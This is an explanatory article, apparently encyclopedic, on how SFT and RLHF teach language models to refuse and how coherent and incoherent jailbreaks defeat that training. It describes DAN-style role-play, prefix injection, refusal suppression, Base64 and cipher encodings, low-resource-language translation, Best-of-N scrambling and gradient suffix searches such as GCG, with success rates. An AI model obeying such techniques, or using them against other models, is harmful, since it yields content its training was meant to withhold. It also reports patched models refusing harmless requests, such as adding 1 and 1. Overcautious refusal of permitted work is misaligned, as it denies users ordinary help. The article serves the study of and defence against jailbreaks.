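# Coherent and incoherent jailbreaks of language models aligned by supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

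## How supervised fine-tuning and RLHF teach refusal, and what a jailbreak is

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are neural networks that write text. Developers train these assistants to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Users wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand in ordinary language, giving the model a role to play or putting the request inside a story. Jailbreaks that people can read, like these, are called coherent. In 2023 researchers also began to find jailbreaks by automated search, which typically produces an incoherent jailbreak, a suffix of unrelated word pieces and symbols that no person can read.

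Coherent and incoherent jailbreaks both work against models that went through broadly the same training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce answers that get high scores from a second model, which developers train on human comparisons of answers.

### From predicting text to answering questions

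A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

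$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until the network gives high probability to the text in a very large corpus, much of it from the web.

This procedure does not separate a question from an answer. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, a standard model continues a single string, while a chat model continues a conversation made of messages with roles such as "user" and "assistant". A chat template turns these messages into one sequence of tokens, adding control tokens that mark where each message starts and ends and which role it belongs to. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that these formats can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. The openly released model families Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 each have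 their own markers, which *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists. Gemma 2's template has no slot for a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation.

In a jailbreak, the attacker normally controls only the words inside the user's turn. The template then closes that turn and opens the assistant's, and the model predicts the first token of its reply. Safety training can affect the reply only through the probabilities the model assigns from that token on.

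A pretrained model can produce harmful text because its corpus contains some. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open chat models, is fairly frank about this. Meta left out certain sites with a lot of personal information but did no further filtering, partly because it expected a model that had seen such material to need fewer examples in safety tuning. A hate-speech classifier then rated about 0.2% of the English documents it scored as more likely toxic than not. (That is a count of hateful language. It is no estimate of how many documents explain how to commit a crime.)

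Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, try to turn "the model imitates its corpus" into a theorem. They split every prompt into a concept, which is the information at stake, and a query, which is the wording around it, such as "Tell me how to". Then they bound how far the model's distribution over answers can lie from the true one. They measure the distance by total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $\alpha$ is the share of harmful concepts among the prompts in the corpus, then

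$$\text{average error on harmful prompts} \;\le\; \frac{\text{bound on the average error over all prompts}}{\alpha}$$

With an overall bound of 0.02 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so the model must imitate harmful text rather well. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound on that error is 2, which rules out nothing. The theorem is therefore informative only where harmful material is reasonably common. A model may also learn rare harmful material, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

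### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want. For safety they add harmful requests paired with refusals. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer only. (Meta set the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, so the model learned to write answers without also learning to write users' questions.) Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a very short refusal the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is about 1.02. If training raises them to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.17.

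Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the refusal to each prompt in the dataset. The loss includes no harmful answers, so a compliant answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one.

The datasets are small next to the pretraining corpus. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts for the supervised stage of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Meta stopped collecting annotations at 27,540 for *Llama 2*, and only a few thousand of its demonstrations concerned safety. Its annotators used lists of risk categories and question styles to write prompts that they thought might draw out bad behaviour, then wrote a safe reply to each. Supervised safety tuning remains the most common method, and developers use it both before and after RLHF, according to *Latent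 Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025).

Developers also have to keep the model from refusing too much. Some add borderline prompts, which look harmful but aren't, to the training data. Meta built a test set of 210 such prompts, including a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack, and found that wrong refusals became more frequent as the share of safety data grew. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, wrong refusals stayed at about 0.05%. Because developers don't train models to refuse everything unfamiliar, an attacker may be able to get a harmful request answered by putting it in an unfamiliar form.

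### The reward model and the RLHF objective

RLHF starts from the SFT model. Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x, y)$, by minimising the comparison loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The difference between two rewards has a direct reading: it is the log odds that a labeller prefers the first answer. A gap of 5 in favour of a refusal means odds of about 148 to 1, or a 99.3% chance that the labeller picks the refusal.

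What the reward model learns about refusal depends on what the labellers saw and how they were instructed. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations, so the original recipe did not mainly teach refusal. A year later, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In 18% of its safety comparisons, labellers preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one, which is the contrast that matters most for a jailbreak. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. The safety reward model matched the labellers' preferences on 64.5% of Meta's safety test pairs overall, and on 94.3% of those where labellers had called one answer significantly better.

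Meta used the safety score as the reward if annotators had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, this threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers, so an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could still be rewarded for being helpful.

In the last stage the model (in this setting often called the policy) generates answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to maximise

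$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model the process started from. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty, which are that it keeps the model close to text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

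Meta shows the effect of safety RLHF by comparing two responses to a request for a scam email. A version of the chat model with only supervised fine-tuning wrote the email, while the final version, after safety RLHF, refused and explained why.

### Why the probability of complying stays above zero

The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

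where $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing by a constant that depends only on the prompt makes the probabilities sum to one. RLHF at its optimum reweights the answers the starting model already had. When one compares two answers to the same prompt, that constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{comply})}{\pi^*(\text{refuse})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})} \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}\right)$$

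Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.8, where compliance and refusal are each a single answer. The odds of complying are then 0.25. If the refusal's reward is higher by 5 and $\beta = 1$, multiplying these odds by $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$ gives new odds of about 0.0017. Someone who sampled 1,000 independent answers to the same request would still have about an 81% chance of getting at least one compliant reply.

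In practice, $\beta$ is much lower. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones, on rescaled rewards. Only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters, so at $\beta = 0.01$ a gap of 0.05 has the same effect as the gap of 5 above, and a gap of 1 would in theory multiply the odds by $e^{-100}$. That figure assumes training reaches the optimum, which it may not. Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The formula shows which way training shifts the odds and why, but it doesn't reliably predict how far they move.

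Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum but does without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

where $\rho_w$ is the policy's probability for the preferred answer divided by the reference model's, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer, so that $\beta \log \rho$ plays the part of the reward.

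Su and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty. They argue that supervised fine-tuning leaves harmful answers possible, and that the penalty keeps them possible after RLHF, even if their probabilities come close to zero. They therefore leave the reward unchanged and make the reference more cautious. For harmful prompts, they compute the reference probabilities with a sentence in front that asks for ethical answers. With DPO, this lowered the success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests, from 42.0% to 36.95%, averaged over plain requests and ten kinds of attack. The odds formula predicts such a drop when the reference odds go down. The gain was modest, though, and the model was still weak, complying with 23.5% of the requests without any attack.

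Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) make a more general argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's output distribution as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part. Each sentence of a prompt shifts weight toward whichever part makes that sentence more likely. If the ill-behaved part starts with a weight of 0.001, and an attacker writes seven sentences that are each three times as likely under it as under the well-behaved part, its odds grow by a factor of $3^7 = 2187$ and its weight rises to about 0.69. Using this mixture, Wolf and colleagues prove that if training shrinks the ill-behaved part without removing it, some prompt brings the behaviour back, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length.

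The "not removed" condition is nearly always met, because a language model gives practically every string some non-zero probability. How much the result proves therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the two parts stay distinguishable sentence after sentence, for which Wolf and colleagues offer measurements on the LLaMA models. The mechanism also fits some jailbreaks better than others. A long role-play that builds up a malicious persona looks much like the seven sentences above, but a short suffix of symbols has no obvious resemblance to them.

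### The gap holds only near the training data

So far the example has assumed a gap of 5 on every input. However, the reward model is not used after training. The trained network reproduces the gap on prompts like those in its training data, but its behaviour on other prompts depends on how its weights generalise.

A change of wording can then hurt twice. Put the same request inside a story, and suppose that the reference model, which has seen a great many stories continue, now complies with probability 0.9. The odds before RLHF are 9. If the gap of 5 carries over in full, the final model complies about 6% of the time. If only a gap of 1 carries over, it complies about 77% of the time. (These are toy numbers, but both of these quantities do depend on the input.)

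Meta saw a version of the problem during development. A reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the chat model starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so Meta collected new comparisons every week from the latest versions of the chat model. Meta also had its annotators cover a range of prompt styles, including false premises, appeals to authority, metaphor, role-play, misspelling and languages other than English. Nearly all of these are things a person would write. The list includes no strings found by search, which is unsurprising because the paper appeared in July 2023, the same month as the best-known method for finding them.

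Two years later, OpenAI still described refusal training as brittle. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), this training teaches a model to decide from the apparent intent of the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse outright. The paper gives an example of two prompts that ask for exactly the same information in slightly different words. OpenAI's o3 refused one and answered the other in full.

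For GPT-5, OpenAI based safety training on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the prompt is harmful. Supervised fine-tuning still comes before reinforcement learning, but the reward is now $h \times s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores compliance with the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. A detailed harmful answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.1, and a refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative might get 0.6. In a controlled comparison, this method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also aims to replace bare refusals with explained and constructive ones. The reward for such training still comes from a learned scorer on a finite set of prompts, so it is still unclear how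 far the behaviour generalises to unfamiliar inputs.

### A formal definition

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field, define a jailbreak in three steps. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the aligned model $M$ would normally refuse, and applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to it. The model answers the transformed prompt. A judge then compares the answer with the original request:

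$$P_j = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j), \qquad \text{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}$$

The judge may be a rule, another model or a person, and there is some dispute about which to trust. It has to check the response against the original request because the transformation can change the wording beyond recognition. Suppose an attacker wants forbidden recipe X and asks for a story in which a chef explains it to an apprentice. If the model writes the story but never gives the recipe, the jailbreak has failed, even though the model did what the transformed prompt asked.

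Xu and colleagues consider only attacks made through the prompt. They exclude attackers who fine-tune the model themselves and those who write the first words of the model's answer, a technique known as prefilling. In Su and colleagues' terms, an attacker working through the prompt keeps the concept and changes the query, for example by appending a string of symbols or inventing a grandmother who used to read recipe X aloud.

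Attackers with white-box access can use the model's weights and gradients, which anyone can do with an openly released model. Those with black-box access, such as customers of a commercial service, see only inputs and outputs. Some attacks combine the two by developing the adversarial text on an open surrogate model and then sending it to a closed one. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on, and it is universal if the same adversarial text works on many different requests. An attack can have either property without the other. For example, a suffix may work for a hundred requests on one model but for none on another.

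The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the judge returns "true". If an attack works on 37 of 100 requests, its ASR is 37%. The ASR depends on the set of requests, the judge and the number of attempts allowed. As the 1,000 samples above showed, a model that almost never complies on one attempt can look quite unsafe when many are allowed.

### Perplexity, and what makes a jailbreak coherent

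Researchers often use perplexity to tell gibberish from prose. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood of a text's tokens. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each conditional on the tokens before it,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4}$, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.0001 each give a perplexity of 10,000. A fluent sentence has a perplexity near the low end of this range, and a random string of word pieces has one near the high end. The same text can have different perplexities under different models.

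Low perplexity and coherence are different, because added text can be readable to a person, probable under a model, or relevant in meaning to the request without being all three. These properties usually occur together.

| Added text | Readable to a person | Perplexity | Meaning that bears on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story around the request | Yes | Low | Yes |
| A suffix of unrelated word pieces | No | High | None that a person can find |
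| One word repeated fifty times | Yes | Low | No |
| A plain question with stray symbols in it | Yes | Raised | Yes |
| The request in a cipher | Only after decoding | High | Yes |

The repeated word scores low because after a few repetitions the next one is easy to predict. For the stray symbols, Su and colleagues give the harmless example of a question about who James Bond is, followed by a run of random characters. This text presumably appears in no corpus, but people still understand it immediately.

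The distinction between the two kinds of jailbreak rests on two of the three properties, readability and meaning. A jailbreak is coherent if its added text is readable language and works through what it says, such as a role, a story or an argument. It is incoherent if the added text cannot be read as language. Perplexity is a convenient stand-in that a computer can calculate. A few cases, such as ciphers, are borderline. "Incoherent" describes how the text looks to people, and whether the model extracts something systematic from it is an empirical question.

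How an attacker made the text doesn't determine whether it is coherent either. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods that use gradients and need white-box access to the model they search on. GCG, from July 2023, produces incoherent suffixes. AutoDAN (Zhu), from later that year, produces readable ones by building the suffix one token at a time and favouring tokens that read naturally.

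Surveys often sort attacks into token-level ones, which alter individual tokens, and prompt-level ones, which rewrite the request as a whole. This division only partly matches the coherent/incoherent distinction. Xu and colleagues class GCG as token-level and persuasion as prompt-level, which fits that distinction. But their token-level group also contains "shuffle" attacks, which reorder tokens or insert separators and extra spaces. These attacks need only black-box access, and Xu and colleagues say they leave the prompt intact for a human reader. CipherChat, which puts the request into a cipher, counts as prompt-level although few people could read the result. COLD-Attack, a search method that can include fluency among its constraints, appears in both groups.

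## Handwritten jailbreaks and the first explanations, 2022 to mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon found ways to get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes one early trick, in which the user claimed to be a researcher studying the harms of language models and asked ChatGPT for examples of what a model should not say.

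The best-known trick was a role called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user told ChatGPT to play, and keep playing, a character who had broken free of OpenAI's rules. A typical version was a game in which DAN started with ten points, lost five for every refusal and earned five for every answer given in character. The earliest DAN prompt collected in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is from a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, but the original may be a little older, since the study covered only some of the places where people shared prompts. CNBC ran an article on jailbreaking ChatGPT on 6 February, according to the references of *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of how 92 people write such prompts.

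### What users wrote, and how long it lasted

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from labels users had given them. To group the jailbreaks into families, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked similar prompts and ran a clustering algorithm on the links. This produced 131 families, only eleven of which had nine or more members.

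The original DAN and its close variants form one of the eleven groups. Prompts in another group add claims that ChatGPT is running in a developer mode and must make up an answer if it has none. In a third, ChatGPT plays two characters, and the second always contradicts the first one's polite reply. Others set up a fictional world, declare the conversation an exception to the usual ethics, or require swearing in every sentence. All of these are coherent jailbreaks, and most are hard to pick out by topic because they resemble harmless requests for role-playing games.

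Small families of jailbreak prompts lasted 42 days on average, and large ones lasted 208 days. The DAN family continued to spread until October 2023. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Members of some Discord servers asked one another not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection.

Shen and colleagues then tried five prompts from each large family on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy forbade. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. But the model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the set includes topics it mostly didn't refuse, such as legal advice and political lobbying. On lobbying, the jailbreaks made it a little less willing to answer. Questions about illegal activity are a better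 test. On those, the success rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% on average, and to 100% with the best prompt.

### Competing objectives

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attributed these successes to two kinds of failure in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later researchers still use this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one network to continue text, to follow instructions and to refuse. A prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. In prefix injection, for example, the user asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal would be an odd continuation, because people in the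 pretraining corpus seldom decline right after agreeing enthusiastically.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time. With the added instruction, it writes the phrase 30% of the time, and after the phrase it complies 95% of the time. Its overall compliance rate is then $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.02$, or about 30%. In the odds formula from the previous section, this means the user has found a wording under which the reference model's odds of complying are high.

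Refusal suppression works in much the same way. The user sets rules, such as never apologising, that exclude the usual opening words of a refusal. DAN prompts combine dense instructions about the character with a request to start each answer with DAN's name.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the RLHF objective, which penalizes moving away from the reference model and, for InstructGPT, adds a loss on pretraining text. A larger model trained the same way would therefore have the same conflict.

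### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in a format in which nobody trained it to refuse them. In the odds formula, this is the case where the reward gap does not carry over. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had evidently learned Base64 in pretraining, and they answered some requests in it that they refused in English.

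To test both ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled every response by hand. They counted an on-topic answer as a success even if it was inaccurate.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
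| The same, with "Hello!" as the prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 and three more techniques together | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Each of the 32 requests accounts for about three percentage points. On GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded on seven requests and its "Hello!" control on two, a difference that is suggestive but not conclusive. The result for combined techniques is much firmer. On 317 further requests that Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing the attacks, the same combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

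AIM worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 97% of requests, but Base64 worked for only 3%, because the model usually couldn't read the encoding. A more capable model can thus be vulnerable to attacks that fail on a weaker one. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a harmful request written in it.

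The two failure modes overlap. On GPT-4, Base64 worked on 34% of requests when both the request and the answer were encoded, but on only 9% when just the request was. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. They had no access to the weights or training data of any of these models, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model's defences stop when each is used alone.

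### Strange text that carries a message

Mismatched generalisation explains some attacks that can look like gibberish but have a definite meaning. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, a method that puts the whole conversation into a cipher. The system prompt tells the model that it is an expert in the cipher, explains the rules and gives three enciphered examples of harmful answers. On English questions about crime, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 73.4% of the time in a simple letter-substitution cipher, while GPT-3.5 produced no sensible replies in that cipher. Both models could use ASCII codes, which write each character as a number. On the same questions in ASCII, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 68.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 37.2% of the time.

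The SelfCipher variant complicates this result because it uses no actual cipher. It keeps the talk of a cipher and the harmful examples, but everything is written in plain language. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 70.9%, against 1% with harmful examples alone. The team suggests that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler explanation is that the role and the examples together account for much of the effect, which would make CipherChat partly a role-play attack. The attacker also writes the system prompt, which an ordinary user of a chat service can't do.

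Translating a harmful request can be enough to jailbreak a model. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) ran 520 harmful requests through Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. The attack succeeded on 53% of requests in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic, compared with under 1% in English. Zulu and Scots Gaelic are low-resource languages, meaning that little text in them is available for training. When an attacker tried four such languages and counted a success in any of them, the rate rose to 79%, compared with 11% for four languages with plenty of text, such as Italian and Arabic. The model still has to understand the language, and in Hmong and Guarani about two thirds of the responses were unusable, often because GPT-4 merely identified the language or translated the request. Usable answers also tended to be less detailed than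 those obtained with AIM in English.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scramble, capitalise and alter letters in a request while keeping it legible. They send the result to the model, check the answer and repeat with a new variation until one works or they reach $N$ attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they succeeded on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet had answered 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once, and the attack succeeded on 41% with up to 100 attempts.

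At 500 attempts, scrambling the request had a success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending it unaltered, depending on the model, so repetition alone doesn't explain the results. But the scrambles that worked had nothing discernible in common, and when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful one again, it worked only 15% to 46% of the time. They conclude that the method depends on varying the input rather than on any particular scramble.

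They also found that success grows with the number of attempts roughly according to a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

Sonnet's two figures above give $b \approx 0.28$, which puts its success rate after 1,000 attempts at about 63%. The growth is slow because requests differ in difficulty. For example, if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 on one request and 0.0001 on another, then after 100 attempts the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second has a 1% chance of having done so, so the average success rate is about 50%. After 10,000 attempts, the average is only 82%.

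Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, starts from such differences between requests and argues that the true curve is not a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as $N$ grows, which matters when extrapolating to very large numbers of attempts. His experiments used small open models and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, so they don't show whether the same is true for scrambled spelling on commercial models. When Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 text attempts to forecast results at 10,000, they were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

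None of these attacks fits the coherent/incoherent division well. The definitions in the previous section concern text that an attacker adds to a request, whereas translating or scrambling a request changes the request itself. A Zulu speaker can read a request in Zulu, but the attack works because of the language, not because of a story or an argument. An enciphered request is unreadable at sight, yet it fails unless the model recovers its exact meaning. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism and gives encoding and obfuscation their own family, separate from role-play and persuasion. That seems the better choice, because a high success rate for ciphers or Best-of-N is poor evidence about either role-play or meaningless suffixes.

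### Optimisers that failed on text and worked on images

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried to generate adversarial prompts with an optimiser instead of writing them by hand. They tested two methods, ARCA and GBDA, which search for tokens that make a chosen output likely. The attacker could set 30 tokens in the user's turn and aimed to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. With the adversarial tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and 61% on a version of LLaMA tuned for chat only. On Vicuna, which had been fine-tuned to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

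The failure on Vicuna could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the optimisers were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases known to have a solution. For instance, a model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the preceding words have left a bracket open, it may close the bracket instead. They found such rare cases on GPT-2 by brute force, then tested whether the optimisers could find any input with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 30.6%. The failure on Vicuna was therefore not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

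Text is hard for these methods because tokens are discrete. A gradient shows how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, but swapping one token for another is never a tiny change. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so Carlini and colleagues turned to open models that accept images. In these models, a vision network converts the image into vectors and feeds them to a language model alongside the text. The researchers adjusted the pixels by gradient descent, for at most 500 steps, to make a harmful opening more likely, and succeeded every time on every model. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, was built on Vicuna with Vicuna's weights unchanged.

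Vicuna's fine-tuning had not removed the inputs that made it produce harmful text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would find text inputs with the same effect. The result for images might not carry over to text, because an image can produce vectors that match no sequence of tokens.

### Patching jailbreaks one at a time

In mid-2023 it was thus still reasonable to believe that a jailbreak took human ingenuity and that developers could patch each one as it became known. People had written or designed nearly all the text attacks that worked, and patches seemed to help. Every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests failed on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. When Yong and colleagues retried some of the same attacks on the June version of GPT-4, Base64 succeeded on 0.2% of requests and prefix injection on 2.5%.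 AIM still worked on 56%. (The requests differed from Wei and colleagues', so the drop may not be entirely due to patches.)

However, such patches also blocked harmless requests. Claude refused even a harmless question if it came inside a role-play jailbreak, and the November version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with a known jailbreak. The prompts in Shen and colleagues' large families had an average success rate of 10.3% on that version, down from 67.1% on the June version. The model had apparently become sensitive to the wording of the prompts. By putting typos into 10% of the words and trying several variants, Shen and colleagues raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%.

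Wei and colleagues had already argued that patching would not be enough. Claude resisted all the role-play attacks, but for every request in their curated set, at least one of the other attacks worked. Combining techniques makes defense harder, since 20 simple techniques give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Two of their attacks were also partly automated, with GPT-4 picking out the sensitive words to disguise in one and Claude coming up with Base64 by itself in the other. Wei and colleagues left open whether attackers could automate the discovery of jailbreaks, or find stronger ones with white-box access. In July 2023, researchers answered both questions with an automated search for suffixes.

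## Incoherent suffixes found by gradient search, from July 2023

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would succeed against models such as Vicuna. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) presented one a month later, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix, 20 tokens long by default, that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, so the attacker doesn't have to invent a role or a story.

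### Earlier gradient searches over text

GCG combines techniques that were several years old. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. In one example, changing a single character in an article changed the classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

To find such changes without trying them all, they used the way text enters a network. Each character or token arrives as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a 1 in the place of the chosen item and 0 everywhere else. The loss is a smooth function of these numbers, so one forward and one backward pass through the network give its gradient with respect to all of them. Write $g_{i,v}$ for the gradient entry that belongs to token $v$ at position $i$. Replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ changes the loss by roughly

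$$\Delta_{i}(v) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

HotFlip relies on this estimate to choose its changes, although it can be badly wrong for a change as large as a swap.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used the same estimate to look for short sequences that work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, shortlisted replacements for each position and kept the combinations with the lowest loss. Putting three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another sequence made GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user's input.

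Some of these triggers had an obvious explanation. In a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, putting "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of true inferences as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues link such triggers to known biases in the dataset. The three-word sentiment trigger has no such explanation.

AutoPrompt, a prompt-search method from 2020, relied less on the estimate. As Zou and colleagues describe it, AutoPrompt uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on each one to get its exact loss. At each step, it tries replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. GCG differs mainly in trying replacements at all positions.

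### The target and the loss

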